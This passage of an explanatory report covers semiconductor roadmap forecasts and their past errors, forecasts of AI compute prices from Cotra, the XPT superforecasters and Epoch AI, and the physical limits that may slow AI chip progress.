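By this calculation, density doubles in seven or eight years. It grows about 10% a year, compared with 41% under a two-year Moore's law. Most of the gain comes from lower cells, which raise density by a factor of 1.96 (98 ÷ 50), while closer spacing raises it by a factor of only 1.08 (42 ÷ 39). The calculation is crude, because designers may also change how many gates a cell needs, but other figures are in the same range. The hardware news site Wccftech gives a density gain of up to 80% as CFETs improve. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, in the newsletter Always Be Curious, reports that Intel's experiments with CFETs shrank logic circuits by 30% to 50%, which would raise density by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

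The dates are less certain than the table suggests. In *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, imec places CFETs at the A7 node, and in *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, it expects today's type of transistor to last until A10. The calendar years come from press accounts of imec's presentations, which disagree. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) puts A3 in 2038, and *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*, from the Spanish site Xataka, puts the first CFETs in 2033. Wccftech gives later dates for both, with CFETs in 2034 and A3 in 2040.

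A plan centred on 2034 may already be out of date. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that CFETs would become commercial only in 2036, with the A5 node, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年*, 2026). That is three years later than the date given in mid-2026. Earlier roadmap dates slipped in a similar way. imec's 2022 roadmap had A7 arriving around 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, and a slide that Xataka covered about a year before the 2026 roadmap had A3 arriving in 2035. No manufacturer has announced a date for mass-producing CFETs. TSMC has built a test circuit with about a thousand of them, but an AI chip contains many billions of transistors.

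TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, plans less far ahead but has promised its dates to customers. Its A14 process should enter production in 2028 and use up to 30% less power than its 2 nm process at the same speed. That would allow up to 1.4 times (1 ÷ 0.7) as many operations per joule in the logic circuits. A13, a direct shrink of A14 due in 2029, reduces circuit area by 6%, so about 6% more circuitry fits in the same space.

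TSMC's plans for packaging are much more ambitious. In April 2026 it announced packages that would combine ten large compute chips with 20 stacks of memory by 2028. Such a package could have ten times the transistors of a single chip with no increase in density, but the customer pays for ten chips and the electricity to run them.

### Moore's own forecasts

Moore made his two forecasts long before the industry had a roadmap, and both turned out well. In 1965 he forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year. By 1975 the number had grown about 65,000-fold from the single transistor of the first planar circuit, which is sixteen doublings in roughly sixteen years.

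Kyu recounts that Moore then attributed a factor of about 640 in the growth to larger chips and finer features, and a factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices. Moore thought further cleverness could provide only another factor of four, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

Kyu's figures for microprocessors allow a rough check of Moore's forecast. Intel's 80386 had 275,000 transistors in October 1985, and a processor from May 2004 had 140 million. This is a 509-fold increase in 18.6 years, or one doubling every 2.1 years. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but it's hard to find a better long-range forecast in the history of computing hardware. Moore's company, Intel, spent heavily to make the forecast come true, so his success doesn't show that an outsider could have done as well.

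### Transistor sizes came early

Smaller transistors usually arrived before the dates in the roadmaps. The table compares the dates in two editions with Kyu's dates for when leading microprocessors reached each size. The 1994 edition lists 100 and 70 nm where the industry later used 90 and 65 nm.

| Feature size or node | 1994 US roadmap | 2001 ITRS | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 | – | 1995 |
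| 250 nm | 1998 | – | 1998 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | – | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 100 or 90 nm | 2007 | 2004 | 2004 |
| 70 or 65 nm | 2010 | 2007 | 2006 |
| 45 nm | – | 2010 | 2008 |
| 32 nm | – | 2013 | 2010 |
| 22 nm | – | 2016 | 2012 |

The 1994 roadmap assumed a new generation of chips every three years. From the late 1990s chipmakers took about two, and they reached 130 nm three years ahead of the roadmap. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) noted this acceleration but projected a return to the three-year cycle. That return didn't happen, and by 2012 the industry was ahead again, apparently by four years. The supposed technical barrier of 2003 to 2005 didn't delay the industry either, since 90 nm processors went on sale in 2004.

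However, the later rows exaggerate the lead because the ITRS dates refer to a measured distance between wires, while the microprocessor dates refer to node names. A "22 nm" processor from 2012 may not have had the 22 nm half-pitch that the ITRS scheduled for 2016. The evidence from the 1990s is stronger because node names still described real features then.

The last ITRS, from 2015, was also too pessimistic. Its contributors expected shrinking transistors to stop being economical around 2021, yet TSMC and its customers are still spending money on smaller ones in 2026. But the contributors were roughly right that the end of shrinking was near. Each generation used to reduce length by 30%, while the steps from 48 to 45 to 42 nm are reductions of only 6% to 7%.

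### Memory forecasts did not improve with time

Kyu tracked the planned size of a DRAM memory cell through eight editions of the ITRS and IRDS, and his figures show that the forecasts did not become more accurate as their target dates approached. The table lists what each edition gave for 2013 and 2017, in millionths of a square micrometre. The final entry in each column dates from the target year itself, so it is probably close to what manufacturers had achieved.

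| Edition | Cell size for 2013 | Cell size for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,100 | – |
| 2003 | 6,100 | 2,500 |
| 2005 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2007 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2009 | 3,840 | 1,300 |
| 2011 | 3,140 | 1,300 |
| 2013 | 4,700 | 1,600 |
| 2017 | – | 2,650 |

The most accurate forecast for 2017 was the oldest, made 14 years in advance, which was only 6% too low. The 2011 edition's forecast for 2017 was a cell half the size of the one in the 2017 edition. Even for 2013, just two years ahead, the 2011 edition was less accurate than the 2001 edition.

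The 2007 breakthrough explains much of this. The working group sped up its schedule in two successive editions afterward, then had to slow it down when manufacturers couldn't keep pace. Before 2007 the group had extended a fairly cautious trend, which turned out to be about right. This is only one of hundreds of rows in the tables, and the 2003 forecast may have been accurate partly by luck. Still, it shows that experts can overreact to promising laboratory results.

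### Clock speeds fell far short

The 2001 ITRS gave a clock speed of 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles per second) for 2001, 6.7 GHz for 2007 and 28.8 GHz for 2016, or growth of 21% a year. Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, was even more optimistic in April 2002, predicting 30 GHz by 2010.

Semiconductor Engineering's 2014 article *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* reports that clock speeds doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s until 2002. It adds that ten years after Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, no standard commercial processor ran even twice as fast. Kyu, writing after 2017, described clock rates as often above 3 GHz. The ITRS clock-speed forecast for 2016 was about seven times the speed of a 4 GHz processor.

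The clock-speed forecast was too high mainly because voltage did not fall as planned. The ITRS engineers expected it to fall from 1.0 volt in 2004 to 0.4 volts in 2016, when a chip would run at 28.8 GHz and use 288 watts. Leakage prevented designers from lowering the voltage that far. Switching power is proportional to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage, so at 1.0 volt the same chip would have used (1.0 ÷ 0.4)² = 6.25 times as much power, or 1,800 watts. Keeping power at 288 watts would have meant reducing the clock speed by the same factor, to 4.6 GHz. This calculation leaves out leakage power and other design changes, but it accounts for nearly all of the error.

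The engineers knew about the problem. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a chart on which the heat per square centimetre of Intel's chips was rising towards that of a nuclear reactor and then a rocket nozzle. The ITRS groups listed leakage among their greatest challenges and warned that it would be hard to keep performance growing at the historical rate through better transistors alone. They still put the high clock speeds in the tables because the tables were meant to show what the industry would need.

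Chipmakers then used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, more than 20 in some cases, all working at the same time. Total performance kept rising even though each core had nearly stopped getting faster. The ITRS's 2000 update had forecast that memory circuits would fill 94% of a chip's area by 2014, but the move to multiple cores made that forecast wrong because designers needed much of that area for logic.

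### Lithography went wrong in both directions

Lithography is the step in which a factory uses light to print the circuit pattern on silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer details, so engineers long expected ordinary optical lithography to reach its limit soon and expected to need a completely different method.

People in the chip industry repeatedly predicted the limit of optical lithography too early. According to Semiconductor Engineering, some predicted its end in 1977, and others declared it dead in 1986. In a 2001 talk recorded in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments recalled that when he joined the company, engineers expected the method to fail at feature sizes of about 1 micrometre. By the time of his talk, manufacturers were using it at about 0.1 micrometres.

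These mistakes had practical consequences. At a SEMATECH workshop in the late 1980s, lithography experts considered X-rays for printing features of 0.35 micrometres. They didn't foresee that manufacturers could print features that small with I-line, an optical method they already had. According to Spencer and Seidel, the industry didn't settle on I-line until 1994. Processors with such features went on sale a year later.

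The economist Rebecca Henderson studied the episode in a 1995 paper subtitled "The unexpectedly long old age of optical lithography". She concluded that understanding how a technology develops requires studying its social context as well as the technology itself. Even her description of optical lithography as being in old age was premature, because chipmakers were still using it nearly twenty years later.

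Engineers made the opposite mistake with the intended successor, extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength. Doering said in 2001 that a commercial EUV system might be ready by 2008 or earlier and would take the industry below 50 nm. In April 2014, speakers at an industry conference were still complaining that EUV kept being delayed, so the forecast was at least six years too early. By then, chipmakers had used optical methods to introduce nodes named 45, 32 and 22 nm.

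The two mistakes are related, because engineers kept finding ways to improve optical lithography, such as small corrections to the printed pattern, which let manufacturers do without EUV for longer. A forecaster in 2001 could have been wrong about both printing methods and still right about the size of transistors, which is what chipmakers' customers cared about.

### What the errors have in common

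In several of these cases, engineers identified a real obstacle but misjudged how their colleagues would respond. Optical lithography had limits, but engineers overcame one after another. Heat threatened clock speeds, and no solution preserved the trend, so designers had to abandon faster clocks and get their extra performance from more cores. Engineers could use physics to predict where problems would arise, but not whether someone would find a way around them or which measure of progress would suffer.

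Other cases don't fit this pattern. With EUV, engineers correctly saw the need for a new technology but underestimated how long it would take to develop. The memory working group expected too much from a solution that researchers had already found. The forecast that memory would fill 94% of the chip failed mainly because forecasters misjudged what designers would want.

There are also fewer independent cases than there appear to be. The optimistic EUV forecast and the pessimistic ones about optical lithography belong to the same episode. Gelsinger and the ITRS contributors made nearly the same mistake about clock speed within a few months of each other, after everyone in the industry had seen the same 15 years of rapid growth.

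Selection bias is a more serious problem. Speakers at industry conferences like to retell failed predictions of the end of Moore's law because they make good stories, while hardly anyone remembers an engineer who correctly said that some material would never work. These cases can therefore show that competent experts make large errors in both directions, but not how often they do or whether optimism is more common than pessimism. Finding that out would require scoring every number in a whole edition of the ITRS.

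## What have AI forecasters predicted about the price of computation, and how much depends on it?

AI forecasters need to know how much computation a dollar will buy, because this helps determine how large a model anyone can afford to train. The best-documented price forecasts soon proved wrong, mainly because the forecasters misjudged prices at the time. But in the models that use these forecasts, growth in spending matters more than chip prices, at least until spending stops growing.

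### Cotra's hardware forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on when AI might become powerful enough to change the whole economy, which she called "transformative AI". *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the report, gives her main results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The post adds that the foundation had about $20 billion, so its beliefs about AI could affect many grants.

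Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation done over the whole of evolution. These differ enormously, so her estimate was a very wide probability distribution. She then forecast how much computation a developer could afford in each later year:

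affordable computation = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on one training run × gain from better algorithms

The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below the affordable amount.

For the first factor, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 32% more computation each year. Hadshar quotes her reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Progress had been slower from 2008 to 2018, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But an earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of technology. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip fitted a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

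She expected a one-off gain of about six times within five to ten years as chipmakers specialised their chips for deep learning. A factor of three would come from spending less on moving data, and a factor of two from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. In the longer run she expected progress in ordinary silicon to level off, but she was willing to bet that something else, perhaps computing with light, would eventually surpass it.

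Cotra considered her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the estimates in her report. Other estimates were more uncertain, but nobody could have settled them in 2020. Semiconductor professionals, however, were already writing detailed forecasts of hardware costs. She had not read these forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts, and she expected that talking to one could easily change her mind. She thought her forecast was reasonably solid until about 2040 and much less reliable after that.

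### The correction of 2022

Cotra's original figures imply that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, raised that figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

Hadshar quotes the three corrections behind the change. Cotra had used Nvidia's V100, which was already being phased out, and its replacement, the A100, gave two to three times as much computation per dollar. She had used a rental price of about $1 an hour, but big companies paid two to three times less. She had also assumed that programs reached a third of a chip's peak speed, but they had since improved to about half. Multiplying these corrections, using the middle of each range, gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4, which accounts for almost the whole increase.

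These corrections were mostly to Cotra's estimate of what computation cost at the time of writing, and none were to her 2.5-year halving time. At that rate, the price correction equals about eight years of progress.

An early critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, argued that her 2.5-year halving time for the price of computation was too optimistic for the next 50 years. So far it looks slightly pessimistic, since the price-performance of AI chips has probably doubled every 1.7 to 2.6 years since 2007. But only a few of those 50 years have passed.

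### The superforecasters' answer

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about threats to humanity. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

In one question, participants forecast the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s from a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, giving a median and four other percentiles for each date. Hadshar, writing with FRI, converted the answers into the units of Cotra's model. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price halves every 4.1 years, so a dollar buys 18% more computation each year.

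Epoch AI estimated that by 2023 the best graphics chip already gave 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. This is six times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 and nearly three times the top of their range. At 18% growth a year, their median would not have reached the 2023 level until about 2035.

Cotra's revised figure was much closer. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* extends Epoch AI's estimate along its past trend to 5.97 × 10¹⁸ for 2025, which makes Cotra's 3.8 × 10¹⁸ too low by a factor of 1.6. Even this error may be partly due to a difference in definitions. Cotra counted only the half of peak speed that programs actually reach. Expressed as peak speed, her forecast would be 7.6 × 10¹⁸, which is somewhat too high.

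A rough calculation for a single chip gives a lower figure than Epoch AI's, but it is still above the superforecasters' range. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak for two years performs about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP. At the 2023 price of about $30,000, that is 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity. The chip would have had to cost more than $41,000 to bring the result down to 1.5 × 10¹⁸, the top of that range.

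The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, bioweapons and renewable energy. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its summary of the accuracy report, doesn't list a result for the price of computation. The evidence that forecasters were wrong about chip prices therefore comes from Hadshar's comparison with Epoch AI's estimate, not from an official score.

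### Why the superforecasters started too low

The main cause was old data. The question's description linked to a Wikipedia article on the price of computing, and many forecasters used nothing else. One team wrote in its summary that the article didn't cover Nvidia's dedicated AI hardware, such as the H100, and that most members had therefore predicted future prices worse than those already achieved. It also reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Although some participants noticed the mistake during the tournament, the overall median was still several times too low.

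This error was avoidable and had little to do with foreseeing technology. One participant remarked that forecasts for 2024 should have simply extrapolated the status quo. Across the 38 scored questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. On this question, such a rule would also have worked well if it had started from the right price.

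Part of the difference from Cotra arises because the organisers asked for a chip's retail price at release, whereas Cotra used what big companies pay. Hadshar thinks this would explain most of the gap if big companies pay two to three times less, as Cotra claimed. The gap is a factor of 5.4, so a discount of that size would leave a factor of 1.8 to 2.7 unexplained.

The disagreement about later progress has other causes. Cotra's short-run forecast included gains specific to machine learning, such as shorter number formats, which didn't count towards the tournament question. Hadshar finds that the long-run difference mostly depends on whether something like optical computing will make computation much cheaper. The superforecasters who expected slow progress mentioned physical limits, a possible war over Taiwan and the slowdown of Moore's law. One team cited a table from the industry's roadmap,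 the IRDS.

We can't learn much about what chip specialists believed from the tournament's experts. Only five or six AI experts, who didn't necessarily know about chips, answered the questions relevant to Cotra's model. This was too few for FRI to analyse separately, so Hadshar combined them with specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons, biosecurity and climate change, which gave 14 to 21 people per question. This group's forecasts tended to be about ten times closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were.

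### A forecast that was much too fast

AI researchers had erred in the opposite direction a few years earlier. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Of the 406 randomly chosen attendees who were invited, 164 completed the survey.

The researchers showed respondents a chart from OpenAI in which the computation used to train leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. They asked how likely this trend was to continue for another five years and for another ten. In the combined forecast, the trend had a more than 75% chance of lasting another ten years.

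Doubling every 3.5 months means growing almost elevenfold each year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a rate of 4.8-fold a year since 2020.

| Growth of training compute | Per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
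|---|---|---|---|
| Trend shown to the respondents | 10.8× | 140,000× | 21 billion× |
| Epoch AI's estimate since 2018 | 4.2× | 1,300× | 1.6 million× |

The ten years don't end until 2028, but at these rates actual growth had fallen behind by a factor of more than 100 after five years.

A cost calculation in 2018 would have shown that the trend would soon become unaffordable. Chips were improving by well under 50% a year, so nearly all of an elevenfold increase had to come from buying more chips or using them for longer. One tournament team later cited a calculation by AI Impacts that the trend would take the cost of the largest training run to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budgets of even the biggest companies.

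Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that developers at first used small groups of chips, which they could enlarge quickly once they saw that bigger models worked better. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. Epoch AI also warns that including two exceptionally expensive game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

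The respondents may also have read the question more loosely than intended. Someone who took "this trend" to mean rapid exponential growth, whatever the exact rate, has been right so far. But the chart gave a specific rate, and anyone who used the answers to plan for 2023 would have expected about a hundred times too much computation.

This error concerns the total computation in a training run, so it doesn't show that AI researchers are too optimistic about chips. But Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament overestimated progress on compute while underestimating progress on AI benchmarks. The superforecasters' estimate of price-performance, however, was low, so these cases give no reason to correct every AI forecaster in the same direction.

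### How much AI timelines depend on these numbers

Hadshar tested how much the disagreement matters by putting the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model while keeping its distribution of training requirements. The last two columns use the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges for all the inputs at once.

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
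|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar (2025 for Cotra, 2024 for the others) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run (same years) | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
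| Halving time of the computation needed, through better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Probability of enough computation by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |

The superforecasters' medians lower the probability for 2050 from 46% to about 20%, and their full range runs from 7% to 32%. The year the probability reaches 50% moves from around 2050 to around 2090.

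Chip prices cause only part of this change. Hadshar identifies growth in spending as the biggest single reason for it, followed by the halving time of the price of computation. This is because the forecasts differ more on spending than on price when extended to 2040. Cotra's price would have halved six times since 2025, so a dollar would buy 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 23 times the roughly 1.0 × 10¹⁹ it would buy on the superforecasters' path. Spending on the largest run would reach $64 billion on Cotra's path, about 490 times the $130 million on the superforecasters' path.

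The two groups reached their spending forecasts differently. Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it had a realistic chance of building transformative AI. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could borrow several times that, so she thought a company could plausibly spend $100 billion on a single training run by 2040. Many superforecasters instead multiplied current costs by a modest factor.

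The superforecasters' median forecast of spending for the end of 2024, $35 million, was also out of date when they gave it. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Cotra's $1 billion was well above the cost of any known training run at that time, and she had become less confident in it after technology shares fell in 2022.

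By 2040, the two paths differ by a factor of more than 10,000 in chips and spending combined. The probability for 2050 falls only by about half, partly because the superforecasters expected faster progress in algorithms, which offsets some of the difference. The other reason is that the possible requirements in Cotra's distribution span many factors of ten, so cutting the affordable computation by several factors of ten rules out only some of those requirements. If the true requirement is near the bottom of the distribution, enough computation becomes affordable soon under either set of forecasts, and the hardware forecast hardly matters.

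With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070, but when FRI asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. FRI defined transformative AI by a year of economic growth above 15%, which may be harder to achieve than having enough computation to train the AI. Hadshar's results therefore show how sensitive Cotra's model is to its inputs rather than what the superforecasters expected.

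### The same test in a second model

Spending also mattered most in a newer model, the Direct Approach, which Epoch AI released in 2023. It estimates the computation needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which language models improve as developers train them with more computation. Epoch AI extended recent trends to project algorithmic progress and spending.

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) replaced those trends with the tournament forecasts. The median arrival year for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. The chance of it arriving by 2050 fell from 70% to 38% and 49% respectively.

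The price of computation played no part in this 29-year difference, which came from the superforecasters' numbers for spending and algorithms. Hadshar didn't change the model's hardware assumptions because the tournament's hardware question didn't match any input of the Direct Approach closely enough. Spending was again the largest factor. Epoch AI assumed that it would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%.

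### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Epoch AI's trends for leading models since 2018 also show how much of the growth came from better chips. The computation in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run, and Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors. The shares in the last column come from the logarithms of the growth rates, because the three factors multiply.

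| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.52 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.43 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.34 | 27% |
| All three | 3.65× | – | 1.29 | 100% |

Faster chips provided about a quarter of the growth. The product of the three rates, 3.65, is a bit lower than Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.17 because developers don't publish all three numbers for every model. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference when it used only the models with complete data.

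The split also depends somewhat on which models and years Epoch AI includes. The share from additional chips rises from 40% to 48% if only the five largest models at any time are counted, instead of the ten largest. Starting the record in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, possibly because Nvidia introduced its fast matrix circuits that year. Epoch AI left out improvements in the share of peak speed that programs reach. It had figures for only 22 models, and these suggested growth of about 1.1-fold a year.

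Better chips probably contributed even less when measured in money. More chips and longer runs both raise the cost, and together they multiplied the chip-hours in a run by about 2.6 each year (1.69 × 1.53). If the price of a chip-hour also rose by 15% a year, as Nvidia's launch prices did, the cost of a leading training run tripled each year. Hadshar cites a similar estimate by Cottier of Epoch AI, that the cost grew about 3.1-fold a year from 2009 to 2022. On these figures, cheaper computation accounts for less than one-fifth of the growth in training compute, and higher spending for the rest.

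### If spending stops growing

Training runs will probably stop getting longer first. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. They could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster or by spreading a run across several clusters, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

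The number of chips can't keep growing by 69% a year forever either, because companies would run out of money. Cotra assumed that spending on one training run would never exceed 1% of the output of the largest national economy. After reaching that limit, spending would grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year.

If runs stop getting longer, the share of growth from faster chips rises from 27% to 40%, because the remaining logarithms are 0.52 for more chips and 0.34 for faster ones. If developers also stop adding chips, all the remaining growth comes from faster chips, but total growth falls from 3.65-fold to 1.41-fold a year.

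Forecasts of chip progress therefore matter much more if spending levels off. The table shows how long training compute would take to grow a thousandfold if chip speed keeps improving by 41% a year, and if it improves by 20% a year instead.

| What keeps growing | Share from faster chips, at 41% a year | Time to 1,000× at 41% | Time to 1,000× at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, length of runs and chip speed | 27% | 5.3 years | 6.1 years |
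| Number of chips and chip speed | 40% | 8.0 years | 9.8 years |
| Chip speed only | 100% | 20 years | 38 years |

Halving the rate of chip progress delays the thousandfold increase by only about nine months while developers can still add chips and lengthen runs, but by almost 18 years once they can do neither.

The last row assumes that developers keep buying the same number of chips. If they keep to the same budget instead, any rise in chip prices reduces the number they can buy. With chip prices rising 15% a year and speeds rising 41%, a fixed budget would buy about 23% more computation each year (1.41 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.23), and the thousandfold increase would take about 34 years.

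## Why do some experts expect AI chip progress to slow?

Experts who expect a slowdown cite physical limits, rising costs and what people in the chip industry already see. Transistors are approaching sizes at which they stop switching properly, and each new generation takes more money and research but improves chips less. The physical limits are still some way off. By one careful estimate, silicon chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100. Rising costs could slow progress sooner, though nobody knows by how much.

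### What goes wrong in very small transistors

When a transistor is off, a barrier stops electrons from flowing through it. But because of quantum physics, each electron has a small chance of crossing the barrier even without enough energy to get over it. This tunnelling increases steeply as the barrier gets thinner, and somewhere between one and three nanometres it becomes a serious obstacle to shrinking transistors further.

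Very small transistors also vary by chance. Each contains few atoms, and the factory prints it with a limited number of photons (particles of light), so a few more or fewer of either can noticeably change the transistor. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so if one in a billion were faulty, the chip would have 80 faulty transistors.

Even in a perfect transistor, random thermal motion carries some electrons over the barrier, so it leaks current when it is off. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to change by at least 0.06 volts to cut the current tenfold. Making the off current 100,000 times smaller than the on current therefore requires a change of at least 0.3 volts, however small the transistor is. Since the voltage can't keep falling, packing transistors closer together makes each square millimetre hotter, as it has since Dennard scaling ended.

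Small leakage currents add up across the billions of transistors on a chip. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a reported leakage current of 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor. At 0.65 volts, 80 billion such transistors would waste 520 watts, most of the H100's 700-watt rating. However, they also cite a 2014 finding that leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy use. Contributors to the ITRS, an industry roadmap, had predicted that leakage would become the largest part by the late 2000s, so engineers evidently controlled it much better than expected.

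Wires are harder to improve than transistors. A chip uses energy every time it charges and discharges a wire, and a centimetre of wire needs about as much charge as it did decades ago, while transistors need far less. One 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules, but sending a single bit across the chip uses about 0.6 picojoules, and sending it to another chip uses 1 to 10. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains that the extra energy needed to send data between chips is one reason designers try to fit more functions on one chip.

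There is no agreed minimum size for a transistor, and the limit depends on the material. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk cites an estimate that heat prevents silicon gates shorter than 4 to 5 nm from working reliably. A team at Tsinghua University claims to have made a 0.34 nm transistor from graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but mass-producing chips with billions of them would be much harder.

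### A model in which GPUs stop improving

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) models what happens to GPU performance if transistors can't shrink below about the size of an atom. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and measures their ordinary 32-bit speed, without matrix circuits.

It began with 21 features of a GPU and kept two, the process size (the "5 nm" in a node's name) and the number of cores. Together they account for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed:

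log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU about 1.9 times as fast, while halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it only 1.3 times as fast. Shrinking the process still matters a great deal because it makes room for the extra cores.

Epoch AI then extended both trends into the future. The number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years, and the process size had halved every 4.8 years. Epoch AI assumed that the process size would stop shrinking at a limit that is probably below 3 nm but very unlikely to be below 0.7 nm, the width of the thinnest part of an experimental transistor from 2020.

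Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each. Past GPUs had between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core, and Epoch AI assumed that designers couldn't go much below 600,000.

Nobody knows either limit exactly, so Epoch AI simulated 1,000 possible futures. For each one, it drew a limit on transistor size, a minimum number of transistors per core, and one of four growth rates for the number of cores. In each simulation, chip speed rises steadily until transistors stop shrinking, then rises more slowly, then levels off. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and speed levels off in 2033. The simulated plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second).

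### How the plateau compares with chips in 2026

Nvidia lists its Rubin chip at about 130 trillion ordinary 32-bit FLOP/s, just above the bottom of Epoch AI's forecast range. The top of the range is 7.7 times higher, and the fastest GPUs would reach it in about 2034 if their speed kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it did in Epoch AI's data. Progress is therefore still consistent with the forecast by the forecast's own measure, although Rubin needs two large pieces of silicon to reach its listed speed.

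But AI developers rarely use ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The H100's matrix circuits already perform 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, about the top of the range, and the B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's model leaves out matrix circuits, so its plateau isn't a limit on AI performance. It also leaves out stacking circuits in three dimensions and doesn't model heat directly.

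The model's reliance on process size is another weakness. The sizes in node names used to match real dimensions closely, but they are now only labels. imec's planned A3 node, nominally 0.3 nm, would be below the model's 0.7 nm boundary even though its transistors would be 39 nm apart. The model's predicted date looks more plausible than its predicted size, because imec expects transistor spacing to stay at 42 nm for years after about 2030, and the 2022 IRDS expected shrinking to level off around 2028.

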